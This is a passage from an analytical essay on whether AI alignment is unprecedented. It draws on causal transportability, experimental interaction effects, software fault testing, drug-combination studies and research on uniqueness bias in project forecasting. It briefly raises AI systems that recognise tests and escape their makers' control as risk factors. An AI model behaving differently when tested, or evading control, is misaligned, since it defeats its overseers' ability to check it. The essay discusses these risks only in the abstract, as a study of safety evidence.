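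A property might also matter only in combination with others. In Butler and Finelli's work on software, frequent inputs made testing impractical only when the required reliability was very high. If we studied only programs with modest requirements, the frequency of inputs would seem irrelevant. Shalizi, a statistician who has reviewed Salmon's work, allows for this by stating the idea in terms of whole combinations of properties. He counts a difference between two combinations as relevant only if they give the outcome different probabilities.

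Properties can pass Salmon's test for uninteresting reasons, though. Suppose AI companies in California test their systems more carefully than companies elsewhere. "Built in California" would then change the probability that a system is safe, even though moving a company to Nevada wouldn't make its systems less safe. We could discover this by comparing companies that test equally carefully, but only if we had thought to record how carefully they test.

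Salmon wanted the final classes to be homogeneous, so that no further property made any difference within them. A reply to his theory, also called *Statistical Explanation* (online 2022), argues that scientific explanations cannot in general meet this condition. With a few dozen fields to compare, we would run out of cases long before we ran out of properties to divide them by. If no field has had all three of alignment's properties, we have no case from which to estimate the probability we want.

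### Carrying results from one field to another

Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, study when researchers can apply a causal effect measured in one population to another. They call this transportability. In a typical case, researchers have tested a treatment in one city, and doctors in a second city want to know how well it would work there but can't run their own trial.

In Pearl's notation, P(y | do(x)) is the probability of outcome y if someone intervenes to bring about x, as in an experiment. It can differ from the probability of y among cases where x happened without intervention. For example, patients who ask for a drug may be sicker than others, so they may do badly even if the drug helps.

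Suppose the two populations differ in how common some property z is. An asterisk marks the probabilities in the second population. The simplest transport formula is then:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

For each value of z, we take the effect of x measured in the first population, weight it by how common that value is in the second, and add up the results. The formula assumes that x has the same effect in both populations once we hold z fixed. It also requires some evidence from the first population for every value of z that occurs in the second.

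To apply this to safety methods, let x be the use of some method and y its success, and let z record whether people could recover from a failure. The figures here are invented:

| | Method succeeds | Share of cases in first field | Share of cases in second field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | 95% | 90% | 10% |
| Unrecoverable | 40% | 10% | 90% |
| All cases | | 89.5% succeed | 45.5% succeed |

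In the first field, the overall success rate is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.895. In the second, it is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.455. The method works equally well on each type of case in both fields, but its overall success rate in the second is about half that in the first. It would be badly wrong to expect 89.5% success in the second field, or to decide that the second field is too different for the first to be any guide.

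Now suppose the first field had no unrecoverable cases. Its practitioners would know that the method succeeds in 95% of recoverable cases, but not how often it succeeds in unrecoverable ones. In the second field, recoverable cases would contribute 9.5 percentage points to the overall success rate, and unrecoverable cases could contribute anywhere from 0 to 90. The overall rate could therefore be anywhere from 9.5% to 99.5%, and further work in the first field would not narrow that range.

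More complicated cases require a diagram, in which researchers draw arrows from causes to effects and mark each place where the two populations might differ. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) gives three examples. In one, the populations have different age distributions, so researchers should reweight the results by age, as in the formula. In another, a treatment changes some intermediate factor by different amounts in the two populations, so researchers need to weight the results by how the factor responds in the second population.

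The remaining example is the most useful for arguments about uniqueness because it shows that a difference can be real and easy to measure, yet require no adjustment. The populations have the same age distribution but differ in how some measured trait depends on age. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) describes the correct procedure in cases like this as direct transport, which means carrying over the result unchanged. For instance, two companies might run equally dangerous plants, but one logs every near miss and the other logs only the serious ones. Their logs would differ greatly, but using them to adjust our estimate of how well a safety method works would introduce an error.

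Adversarial pressure, one-shot stakes and opacity can each be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. Spam filters and present AI systems provide evidence about cases that are adversarial and opaque but recoverable. Other fields provide evidence about other combinations. Those who worry most think the first AI system capable of taking over would have all three properties. If no earlier case had all three, nobody has measured the success rate used in the formula, and it can't be calculated directly from the rates for the other seven combinations.

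If every property on a list changes how well a method works, a new combination means that we lack direct evidence about the method. This gives people who call alignment unprecedented a better reason to care about novelty. Adding irrelevant properties also makes a combination new, but it doesn't make the existing evidence less useful. If nobody has tried a method on an adversarial, opaque system built in Nevada, we can still use results from such systems built in California, provided that location makes no difference. The triviality objection therefore works only against lists padded with irrelevant properties. People who raise it are right, however, that a lack of direct evidence doesn't show that the method will fail.

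Causal reasoning can't remove the need for judgement, because someone has to draw the diagram. Leaving part of it unmarked amounts to claiming that this part works the same way in both populations. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* proves that, for a given diagram, researchers can transport an effect if and only if a certain structure is absent. So they can sometimes show that no way of combining the available data will work. But the proof doesn't establish whether they have the right diagram, and disagreement about advanced AI is largely about which diagram is right. Collier and Harms, for instance, could both accept the mathematics and still disagree about how much of what people learn from weak systems will hold for strong ones.

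### Where the approaches agree

One practical question is whether a system that passed its tests before release will behave safely afterwards. We can compare the approaches by asking which properties each would count as relevant to that question.

| Property | Engineer's purpose, analogy and cause | Statistics | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system can recognize tests | counts | probably counts, given enough cases | probably counts |
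| The first serious failure is final | affects how much evidence we need | may count, for the wrong reason | probably doesn't count |
| The system was built in California | doesn't count | may count, for the wrong reason | doesn't count |

Choosing properties by purpose, by analogy or by cause gives the same answer in practice, because each approach leads us to ask how a property affects the method. The engineer asks whether the method will work, Bartha asks whether the reason it worked still holds, and Pearl and Bareinboim ask whether its effect is the same. People who look for defeating properties ask nearly the same question, but they concentrate on properties that stop a method from working and may overlook those that only weaken it.

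Statistics is a useful check when there are many comparable cases, but it can mislead without an account of causes. For example, people probably take more care when failure would be final, so projects with one-shot stakes might have a better record than others, but it would be a mistake to conclude that one-shot stakes make projects safer. Appeals to nature are the least useful. They help to exclude absurd properties, but they would also tempt us to drop one-shot stakes altogether.

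Adversarial pressure, one-shot stakes and opacity all still count after this comparison, provided that we match each to the methods it affects, so the choice of these three is not arbitrary. It may be incomplete, though, because other properties, such as how fast a system acts or how long its failures stay hidden, could also affect these methods.

### Fixing the list before comparing fields

People with a good principle for choosing properties can still apply it badly, especially if they know which conclusion they want. One safeguard is to choose the properties before comparing any fields. In the earlier illustration with fifty fields, a field was far less likely to be unique when someone had named the properties in advance.

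Researchers can no longer choose alignment's three properties without knowing that they fit alignment, but they could still define each property exactly before judging other fields. One-shot stakes are common if failure only has to prevent the person who failed from trying again, but very rare if it has to prevent everyone from trying again. Someone who chose between these definitions after looking at the fields could make alignment's combination seem either common or unique.

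The second safeguard is to apply the whole list to every field, including those that might undermine the conclusion. Researchers could take the ten points on which Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI with nuclear weapons and ask whether each also holds for financial markets and constitutions. The people answering should know those fields well and ideally wouldn't know how their answers would be used.

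Fields should also be compared in both directions. Blumson considers measuring how different one thing is from another by counting the properties that the first has and the second lacks. By this measure, a round, brown and delicious macadamia nut differs from a chickpea that is only round and brown, but the chickpea doesn't differ from the nut, because it has no property that the nut lacks. The same asymmetry can hold between fields. A method that worked in a field with all of alignment's difficulties and several more would be very promising for alignment, while a method that works in a field with fewer difficulties is much less reassuring.

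Even the more difficult field might have had some advantage that alignment lacks, so the list should also include properties that make a problem easier. One such property is that AI developers can copy a model and run it thousands of times from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a patient or a country. This advantage is smaller if the model can detect that it is being tested.

These precautions prevent people from adjusting a list to suit their conclusion, but they don't ensure that the properties on it matter. Someone could choose an irrelevant property in advance, such as "must spare a colony of bats", and apply it scrupulously to all fifty fields. It would help if two people who disagreed about alignment each wrote a list and explained how every property on it affects some particular method. If a property appeared on both lists, neither person could easily accuse the other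 of including it just to win the argument.

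## Predicting a new combination from its parts

Two people who disagree about alignment might both accept that it combines adversarial pressure, one-shot stakes and opacity. They might also accept that other fields have dealt with each property and each pair, as spies do with one-time pads and engineers do with spam filters. They could still disagree about how much we can learn from these precedents about a problem with all three.

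One person might argue that people who can manage every pair of the three properties can probably manage all three together. Another might reply that the third property could undo whatever made each pair manageable. Statisticians have a precise way to describe this disagreement, and researchers in engineering, software and medicine have measured how often a combination differs from what one would predict from its parts.

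### Main effects and interactions

Imagine that we had records of a great many projects, sorted by which of the three properties they had. These success rates are invented:

| Properties of the project | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| Adversarial | 90% |
| One-shot | 85% |
| Opaque | 88% |
| Adversarial and one-shot | 78% |
| Adversarial and opaque | 80% |
| One-shot and opaque | 75% |
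| All three | nobody has tried |

A main effect is the change that one property makes by itself. Adversarial pressure lowers the success rate by 5 points, one-shot stakes by 10 and opacity by 7. (Statisticians often average a property's effect over all the settings of the others, but measuring from the easiest case keeps the arithmetic simple.)

A two-way interaction is the part of a pair's effect that the two main effects don't predict. The main effects of adversarial pressure and one-shot stakes predict a rate of 95 − 5 − 10 = 80%. The actual rate is 78%, so their interaction is −2 points. The other two pairs each have an interaction of −3 points.

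A three-way interaction is whatever remains after accounting for the main effects and the two-way interactions. If it is zero, projects with all three properties should succeed 95 − 22 − 8 = 65% of the time. We can also get this from the table by adding the pairs, subtracting the single properties and adding the first row: 78 + 80 + 75 − 90 − 85 − 88 + 95 = 65.

The true rate could still be anything from 0 to 100%. 65% is only what we should expect if nothing new happens when all three properties are combined.

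The prediction is also less certain than the seven rates behind it, because it combines the errors in all of them. If each rate came from 100 independent projects, the 95% margin of error on the prediction would be about 18 points, giving a range of roughly 47% to 83%. With 20 projects of each type, the range would be about 24% to 100%. This uncertainty would remain even if we knew there was no three-way interaction.

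### A result of 10%

Suppose people try projects with all three properties for the first time, and only 10% succeed. The three-way interaction is then −55 percentage points, while the main effects and two-way interactions total −30. Although every precedent was accurate, anyone who relied on them would have predicted a 65% success rate, more than six times the actual rate.

The model in which some method works unless all three properties are present is an extreme case of this. If people always used a method that worked, the first seven success rates would be 100% and the last would be 0%. There would be no main effects or two-way interactions, so the formula would predict 100% for the last rate too. Someone who says that alignment's difficulties rule out every method only in combination is therefore claiming a three-way interaction, and the record of pairs can't show whether they are right.

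People can worry about alignment without claiming that there is a three-way interaction. A 65% success rate would be dreadful if failure killed everyone, even if we could have predicted that rate exactly from the precedents. A three-way interaction is necessary only for the further claim that alignment will go much worse than success with each pair of difficulties would suggest.

### Three lorries on a bridge

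Whether there is an interaction can depend on what we measure. Suppose a bridge can hold 25 tonnes and three lorries weigh 10 tonnes each. Any two can stand on it safely, but it collapses under all three. If we record only whether the bridge stands, we find a three-way interaction and no other effects. If we record the load, each lorry adds 10 tonnes whatever else is on the bridge, so there is no interaction. An engineer who knew the weights and the limit could predict the collapse without having seen three lorries on the bridge.

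The choice of scale also matters in the invented table. Adversarial pressure raises the failure rate from 5% to 10%, and one-shot stakes raise it from 5% to 15%. If we add these increases, we expect projects with both properties to fail 20% of the time. If we instead multiply the effects, a doubling and a tripling, we expect 30%. The rate in the table is 22%, slightly worse than the first prediction and clearly better than the second.

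For all three properties together, multiplying predicts a success rate of about 69%, close to the 65% from subtraction. A result of 10% would be a shock on either scale. We could always invent a scale afterwards on which the pairs implied 10%, but it wouldn't have helped anyone decide beforehand whether to go ahead.

### Clutches and other machines

*System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application* (Li, 2006) reanalysed 113 sets of results from published experiments, mostly in engineering, to find out how common interactions are. Each experiment had at least three factors with two settings each, and tested every combination of settings. Li called an effect "active" if it stood out statistically from the many small effects in the same experiment.

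| Type of effect | Possible effects | Active | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effects | 410 | 170 | 41% |
| Two-way interactions | 569 | 63 | 11% |
| Three-way interactions | 383 | 26 | 6.8% |
| Four-way interactions | 141 | 4 | 2.8% |

Three-way interactions were also usually small. The median main effect was about four times as large as the median two-way interaction, which was more than twice as large as the median three-way one. At those ratios, a typical three-way interaction in the invented table would be about one point, so −55 would be very unusual. But many of the interactions Li found were larger than the median main effect.

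The overall figure of 6.8% is probably too low for alignment. Interactions were more common among factors that also had effects on their own. When all three factors had active main effects, 15% of the possible three-way interactions were active. People who worry about alignment chose adversarial pressure, one-shot stakes and opacity because each causes trouble by itself, so 15% is the fairer comparison.

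Li warned that experimenters often discard unimportant factors before running a full experiment, which may have inflated all the percentages. He also noted that triples soon outnumber pairs as the number of factors grows. Twelve factors form 66 pairs and 220 triples, so at his percentages about 7 two-way interactions and 15 three-way interactions would be active. A longer list of alignment's difficulties therefore gives more reason to expect a three-way interaction somewhere on it, but no more reason to expect one among any particular three difficulties.

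In most of the active pairs, the interaction raised the measured quantity, whether the main effects raised or lowered it. If success rates followed this pattern, two difficulties would usually do less harm together than their separate effects suggest. But this may be partly a matter of scale, since halving a quantity twice leaves a quarter of it, whereas subtracting half of the original amount twice leaves nothing.

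Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so it sometimes removes interactions, but in one of Li's examples it increased their number. The experiment measured the drag in a clutch and had seven factors and nine active two-way interactions. When Li took the logarithm of the drag and repeated the analysis, the number rose to twelve.

### Faults that need several conditions

In software, the conditions that combine to cause a failure can be counted more directly, because engineers can often identify them exactly. A microwave oven might fail only when the power is on "high" and the timer is set to 20 minutes. Testing each setting separately could miss this fault, but testing every pair of settings would reveal it. If the fault also depended on the state of the door sensor, engineers would have to test combinations of three.

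*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier collections. One of these included 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to count the conditions needed to trigger each failure. Testing all pairs of settings would have revealed 97% of those flaws, and the most complicated flaw needed four conditions. In reports on a web browser and a web server, more than 70% of failures needed only one or two conditions. No failure in any of the collections needed more than six.

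This makes testing much more manageable. A device with 20 inputs and ten possible values for each has 10²⁰ combinations of settings. There are 4,845 ways to choose four of the inputs, and each choice has 10,000 combinations of values, which makes 48,450,000 cases. Each test sets all 20 inputs, so it covers 4,845 of these cases. Ten thousand tests would be enough if no two covered the same case, and Kuhn and colleagues thought about 20,000 would be enough in practice.

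Later work broadly agrees. According to *Our Research Program* from NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn worked, nearly all the failures in thousands of reports involved no more than six variables. But engineers can report only the failures they notice, so they might have missed faults that need ten conditions. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* partly answers this worry. In several studies where people could test every combination, testing groups of four to six factors found all the faults that testing every combination did.

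Testing only pairs is less reliable. It can find between 50% and 97% of faults, according to Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009). In the planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, testing pairs found over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of those in the program's engine and interfaces. Kuhn and colleagues also warned that the method may work less well when failures depend on a sequence of events, as when a complicated series of events deadlocked critical processes on the Mars Pathfinder mission.

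### Antibiotics

In *Mechanism-Independent Method for Predicting Response to Multidrug Combinations in Bacteria*, Wood, Nishida and colleagues (2012) asked almost exactly the question in the invented table. They measured how fast bacteria grew with single antibiotics and with pairs, then tried to predict growth with three or four.

In one case, *E. coli* grew at 0.58 of its normal rate with chloramphenicol, 0.47 with ofloxacin and 0.39 with trimethoprim. If the drugs acted independently, we could predict the growth rate with any two of them by multiplying their individual rates. Chloramphenicol and ofloxacin should then have given 0.27, but the bacteria grew at 0.53, so the drugs partly counteracted each other. Ofloxacin and trimethoprim should have given 0.18, but growth almost stopped, at less than 0.01. Chloramphenicol and trimethoprim gave 0.16, somewhat below the expected 0.23.

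To predict the effect of all three drugs, Wood and colleagues began with the product of the three single rates. For each pair, they then added the difference between its actual and expected growth, multiplied by the rate for the remaining drug. Writing g₁ for growth with the first drug, g₁₂ for growth with the first two, and so on, this simplifies to:

g₁₂₃ = g₁g₂₃ + g₂g₁₃ + g₃g₁₂ − 2g₁g₂g₃

We can compare this formula with two other ways of assuming that there is no three-way interaction:

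| Method of prediction | Growth with all three drugs |
|---|---|
| Add and subtract, as in the invented table | about 0.25 |
| Wood and colleagues' formula | about 0.07 |
| Multiply and divide the rates | less than 0.01 |
| Measured growth | 0.11 |

Whether the three drugs together work better or worse than we would predict from their pairs depends on the scale. They work better by the first method and worse by the other two, though the last method is unreliable when one of the rates is nearly zero.

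Wood and colleagues' pair-based formula explained 90% of the variation in growth across all the combinations in their main experiments, compared with 33% when they assumed the drugs acted independently. By another measure, interactions that needed all three drugs added little to the effects of the pairs, accounting for only about 3% of the departure from independence. But the researchers noted that a pair-based method would probably fail if, for instance, one drug were an enzyme that worked only when both of the others were present.

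Katzir, Cokol and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of ultra-high-order antibiotic combinations based on pairwise interactions*, went further with a model in which each drug changes the effective dose of the others. They measured the effects of all 45 pairs of ten antibiotics in laboratory dishes and predicted the effects of 115 larger combinations, including all ten drugs at once. None of the results differed significantly from the predictions, although with only two or three repeats of each experiment, the team could have missed small differences. *Use of multiple pharmacodynamic measures to deconstruct the Nix-TB regimen* reports that data on the drugs singly and in pairs also accurately predicted how a three-drug tuberculosis treatment affected infected mice.

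The main exception is a much larger experiment by Tekin, White and colleagues (2018), *Prevalence and patterns of higher-order drug interactions in Escherichia coli*. They tested eight antibiotics, each at three doses, in 1,512 combinations of three drugs, 5,670 of four and 13,608 of five. They looked for "emergent" interactions, which remain after accounting for the interactions within every smaller group of drugs. These became more common as the number of drugs rose, and increasingly the drugs had a weaker combined effect than the smaller groups implied.

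Tekin and colleagues defined an emergent interaction among three drugs as a departure from the formula that had worked well for Wood and colleagues. The results conflict less than this suggests, because an experimenter can find many departures from a formula that still predicts most of the variation. Tekin and colleagues also rescaled their measurements before deciding what counted as an interaction. Katzir and colleagues point out that emergent interactions depend on the model researchers use to predict the combination, and such interactions seem rare under their own model.

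Chitra, Arnold and Raphael (2025), in *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis*, found a deeper problem with the formula: it mixes two scales by assuming that separate effects multiply but measuring departures by subtraction. For pairs, this gives the same direction of interaction as a consistently multiplicative formula, but for three or more it may not. When they reanalysed data on yeast genes, drugs and proteins with formulas that kept to one scale, roughly 10% to 60% of the higher-order interactions changed direction, depending on the data. They also found significantly less of the weakening that Tekin and colleagues had reported among five drugs.

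### From experiments to fields

These results give some support to the expectation that alignment will go about as well as the pairs suggest. Three-way interactions occur, but large ones are unusual where researchers have looked, so someone who predicts 10% rather than 65% should give a reason. That reason could be a mechanism, such as an engineer's explanation of why a bridge that holds any two of three lorries will collapse under all three. Someone who thinks alignment's three properties leave no working method can say which method each pair leaves and why the remaining property makes that method fail. Other people can then check the explanation without waiting to see how alignment turns out.

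But the person who predicts 65% is also assuming that evidence about pairs of properties in other fields applies to AI systems. Wood and colleagues warned that pair measurements from one strain of bacteria cannot generally predict how a different strain will respond to several drugs. The precedents for alignment are less alike than two strains of *E. coli*. Evidence about one pair of properties comes from cryptography, about another from anaesthetics and about the third from spam filters, and these fields differ in many other ways. A prediction like the successful ones for drugs would require measuring all the pairs on AI systems, which nobody has done.

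The experiments also mostly stayed within a range where the system kept working. Tekin and colleagues chose weak doses so that the bacteria would still grow in mixtures of several drugs. Similarly, if we never load a bridge with more than 5 tonnes, we will see no interaction between lorries, however many combinations we try. If alignment has a threshold beyond which methods stop working, experiments well below it could mislead us about how its difficulties combine.

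Adversaries cause a further problem because they can search for the worst combination of factors, which nothing in a clutch or a dish of bacteria does. If a medical device fails only when four settings coincide, most patients will never encounter the fault, but an attacker can look for those four settings and use them every time. The rarity of such faults is therefore much less reassuring when someone is looking for them. NIST recommends testing combinations for security too, since it helps engineers find many of these faults before attackers do, but engineers can test only the inputs they thought to list.

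Researchers could try to fill in the table's missing row at low stakes. They might give several teams a small, opaque AI system to make safe, set skilled attackers against it, and count only each team's first attempt. They could then repeat the contest with one, two or all three properties removed to measure all eight success rates on the same kind of system. A large three-way interaction would be strong evidence that results for pairs of properties are a poor guide to the result for all three. A small one would be less conclusive, because it might not hold for a system capable of taking over.

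## What happens when planners call their projects unique

Until someone runs such a contest, one way to judge a claim of novelty is to look at how similar claims have turned out. Planners of software, railways and Olympic Games often say that their project has no real precedent, and the best available evidence suggests that they are usually wrong. Researchers use the term "uniqueness bias" for planners' tendency to see their own project as more unusual than it is.

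### A textbook that took eight years

In the 1970s, Kahneman put together a team to write a school textbook on judgement and decision-making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year, he recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'*, he asked everyone to write down how long they would need to finish a draft. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average.

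The team debated for a few minutes, then carried on as if he had said nothing. They finished the book eight years later, and nobody ever used it.

The team made its first estimates by extrapolating from its own plan and the two chapters it had written. Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky later called this the inside view. The outside view starts from what happened in similar cases. Fox knew about those cases all along, but he was as optimistic as everyone else until Kahneman asked about them.

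Divorces, illnesses and trouble with officials held up the book. Nobody could have predicted those particular delays, but the other teams' finishing times already included unexpected delays of their own. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke and doesn't count it as evidence for the outside view. He claims only that a well-chosen set of past cases will give roughly the right range.

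Reference class forecasting is a procedure for taking the outside view. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) describes the steps. Forecasters find similar past projects, work out how their results were distributed, and place the new project in that distribution. They start by assuming it will do no better or worse than the others, then adjust the forecast if they have reason to.

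*Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) gives the example of a railway with an estimated cost of £4 billion. Planners who can accept an even chance of going over budget should add £1.6 billion, and those who want only a 10% chance should add £2.7 billion. British government guidance requires such additions, according to *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018). Planners can make them without knowing what will go wrong, but they need a reference class of similar projects, so anyone who believes their project is unique will see no use for the method.

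### 219 IT projects

In the working paper *Uniqueness Bias* (2024), Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues tested whether managers who see their projects as unique get worse results. They collected records from 34 organizations and interviewed the leaders of 219 completed IT projects, which cost between $77,000 and $4.5 billion. The leaders rated from one to ten how strongly they agreed that their project was unique and therefore difficult to compare with others.

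| Outcome | Projects with data | Link with perceived uniqueness |
|---|---|---|
| Cost overrun | 167 | about 5 percentage points more for each point on the scale (p = 0.012) |
| Extreme cost overrun (76% or more) | 167 | 1% risk at the bottom of the scale, 37% at the top (p = 0.001) |
| Schedule overrun | 108 | no significant link (p = 0.52) |
| Benefits compared with forecast | 38 | no significant link (p = 0.42) |

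The p-value is the probability of finding a link at least this strong if no link existed. Projects rated ten went over budget by about 45 percentage points more, on average, than projects rated one.

The researchers then checked whether the 59 projects that seemed most unusual, those scoring seven or higher, really were. *The Uniqueness Trap* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, *Harvard Business Review*, 2025) reports that they compared these with 6,219 other projects and found a precedent for each of the 59 in the same organization or industry. Five of them, for instance, helped banks comply with new regulations, and each bank had completed similar work before.

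One manager at a logistics company had given the top score to installing a standard software package in the Czech Republic, though the company already ran it at nearly 1,000 other sites. His reason was that nobody had used it in that country before, and he couldn't find local developers who knew it. This was a real difficulty, but the company's head of IT solved it by sending him some of the central team's developers.

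### Did the belief cause the overruns?

*The Uniqueness Trap* calls uniqueness bias the cause of the overruns "from a statistical perspective". The working paper says, more cautiously, that its analysis cannot rule out reverse causation. Managers rated their projects after finishing them, and a manager whose project went far over budget has an obvious motive for saying that no comparison with other projects would have helped.

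Flyvbjerg and colleagues answer that perceived uniqueness was probably more than an excuse, because it also went with complex processing, unknowns in the design and shifting requirements. But then difficulty might explain both why a project seems unusual and why it costs more than planned. In the main analysis, these features didn't help predict extreme overruns once the researchers had accounted for perceived uniqueness. In a fuller model in the appendix, however, unknowns in the design were independently linked to extreme overruns (p = 0.039). The researchers dropped them from the final version because the link was not strong enough.

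The proposed mechanism is that managers who think their project is unique don't learn from other projects. Interviewers asked whether planners had compared the business case with a record of past projects, which could have tested this. But the answers are not among the five characteristics that the working paper lists as most clearly linked with perceived uniqueness, and they don't appear in its final model. Perceived uniqueness also had almost no link with delays, which is odd because ignoring past projects should cause errors in a timetable as easily as in a budget, and Kahneman's own example was about time.

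The 37% figure deserves less weight than the rest. *The Uniqueness Trap* presents it as the share of top-rated projects that had extreme overruns, but in the working paper it is a prediction from a statistical model. The coefficients in a footnote to the working paper give about 30% instead. Both numbers are rough, because only about 27 projects had extreme overruns.

The sample also leaves out all abandoned projects. If Fox had considered only the teams that finished their textbooks, he would have missed the 40% that failed.

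### What counts as a precedent

The finding that all 59 projects had precedents is more persuasive, because it doesn't depend on what caused the overruns. But the researchers had to decide what made two projects similar. They compared scope, which is sensible for estimating costs. Two projects to replace old banking software, however, could match in scope and still differ in whatever makes such work go wrong.

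With a broad enough description, we can find a precedent for anything. At a conference for IT leaders, someone whose company had helped invent mobile texting proposed it as a unique project. Others objected that the telegraph, the telephone and the fax machine were forerunners. Flyvbjerg and colleagues agree with them, and say that hundreds of managers have tried and failed to name a unique project. This reverses the method that made beekeeping unique, because the audience could keep removing properties from the description until another project fitted it.

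The telegraph was still a useful precedent for forecasting adoption. The inventors could have used records of how earlier communication technologies spread to anticipate slow growth followed by a rapid rise, though those records wouldn't have helped anyone write the software.

A claim of uniqueness can also pass a fair test. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025) compared IT with 22 other types of project, using a stated measure by which IT could have turned out to be ordinary, and found that IT had the greatest risk of extreme overruns. This doesn't conflict with the study of managers, because each IT project can have precedents among other IT projects even if IT projects as a group are unusually risky. The paper also gives another reason not to rely on the estimate of five percentage points. Extreme overruns in IT were so large that the fitted distribution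 has no finite average, so a few projects could change the estimate considerably.

### Optimists and pessimists

The managers supposedly underestimated the risk because they thought their projects were unique. People who call alignment unique usually do so to argue that the risk is high, so evidence that managers were too optimistic can't show that these people are too pessimistic. If anything, it counts against developers who expect to solve alignment on schedule. Anthropic, for example, aims to have tools by 2027 that reliably detect most problems in a model, and taking the outside view tends to make forecasts like this more pessimistic.

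The 59 precedents do carry over in one respect, since they suggest that an expert's sincere belief that nothing compares with their work is weak evidence that nothing does. Some claims of uniqueness may also be less than sincere, because a project that seems new can attract more support and funding. Both AI companies and organizations that campaign about the dangers of AI could benefit from this. But the managers were judging their own projects, and nobody has done a similar study of people who warn that someone else's project is uniquely dangerous.

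Treating a problem as unique can also make people too cautious. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue that people who consider each choice separately overlook how risks average out over many choices. Suppose a coin toss wins us £200 on heads and loses us £100 on tails. We might refuse a single toss, but over a hundred tosses the chance of losing money overall is less than one in a thousand. This argument doesn't work if the first tails takes everything we own and ends the game. Critics therefore can't use it to dismiss alignment researchers' caution without first showing that people could recover from a failure.

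Pessimists can take the inside view too. A detailed story about how an AI system escapes its makers' control still describes only one case, and it may seem more probable than it is because it is coherent. But Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend a very similar exercise, the premortem, in which planners assume that their project has failed and explain why. A premortem is a good way to find problems that an optimistic team has missed, but it doesn't give the probability of failure.

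The outside view also cannot supply that probability when failure would kill everyone, because nobody would be left to record the failure. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that the outside view allows for unknown dangers, because whatever went wrong in past projects affected their recorded results, but those records can only include failures that people survived.

### The Moon and nuclear waste

We can learn from even a poor match if we are careful about what we infer from it. NASA's leaders denied that the Apollo programme, which first landed people on the Moon, was unique, though it is an obvious candidate. They said that the basic knowledge, technology and resources already existed, and disapproved of people who considered the programme exceptional.

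*Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) describes how NASA's engineers first estimated that Apollo would cost $10 billion. Their superiors told them that they were wrong to assume everything would work, so they raised the estimate to $13 billion. The leadership then added another $7 billion for the unknown, and Apollo finished on budget. Nobody had calculated the extra sum from a reference class, so this wasn't a test of reference-class forecasting. But it shows that NASA used precedents for the engineering and still left a large margin for surprises. Extra money can pay for fixing mistakes when engineers have time to correct them, but it would be less useful after a failure that nobody could undo.

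In 2004, a senior Swedish official had to estimate the cost of dismantling the country's nuclear power plants and storing their waste for centuries, so that the government could charge the industry in advance. Almost no country had done this, and when the official asked Flyvbjerg for help, Flyvbjerg said he had no data.

The official had noticed, however, that his consultants gave a lower risk of cost overruns than Flyvbjerg had found for roads, bridges, tunnels and railways. People have built those for a long time and usually finish within ten years, so the nuclear work could hardly be less risky. He proposed using the transport figures as a minimum and raising the charge later if necessary. In Flyvbjerg's more recent data, average overruns range from 24% for roads to 40% for railways. Nuclear waste storage has since turned out to have the highest average of 23 types of project, so he was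 right to treat the transport figures as a minimum.

Planners of fusion power plants now borrow figures from other large projects in a similar way. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) acknowledges that the figures may not transfer, but calls borrowing them the only practical way to base such corrections on evidence.

We could try the Swedish approach on alignment. If first attempts at some easier kind of engineering failed a fifth of the time, we might expect the first critical try at alignment to fail at least that often. The official could argue that nuclear work was riskier than road-building because it took longer and people had less experience of it. For alignment, we would have to show that no advantage, such as help from AI systems, outweighed the added difficulties. We would also have to be careful about what counts as failure. An AI system could fail to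 do its job, as a lost space probe does, without killing anyone, so a fifth would be the minimum chance of that kind of failure and not of catastrophe.

### Precedents that nobody learns from

Olympic organizers have plenty of precedents but still struggle to control costs. Ansar, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2026), in *Do projects learn across space and time?*, found reliable cost figures for 23 of the 34 Games between 1960 and 2024. All 23 went over budget, by an average of 159%, with no sustained improvement. Paris, which promised a lean Games using mostly existing venues, went over by 115% in 2024.

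Organizers have learned smaller lessons, such as how to manage crowds and make venues accessible. Ansar and colleagues think larger lessons get lost because each Games has a new city and a committee that disbands afterwards. Some organizers also reject earlier Games as precedents. In 2000 the British Olympic Association wrote that lessons about cost "cannot be accurately extrapolated from the experiences of other cities".

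But bidders may have understood the precedents well. A low estimate helps a city win support, and Flyvbjerg quotes an engineer who admitted that nothing would get built if he and his colleagues gave the true costs. Whatever the reason for the low estimates, a taxpayer could have used the record of past overruns to predict one in Paris, even though that record hadn't helped organizers prevent one.

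Ansar and colleagues contrast the Games with the rocket company SpaceX, which reuses its designs and went over budget by an average of only 1% on 22 missions. AI companies are more like SpaceX in this respect, since each builds a series of systems and can keep its staff and records from one to the next. So they are better placed than Olympic hosts to learn from their own past projects, if lessons from weaker systems still hold for stronger ones.

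## How other fields argued over the same question

Planners usually claim that a single project is unique, but people have also said this about whole fields. They have said that missile-defence software, internet law and genetics each had a special combination of properties, and critics have replied that each property was already familiar from elsewhere. Some of these disputes are old enough that we can see how they turned out.

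### Software for a missile shield

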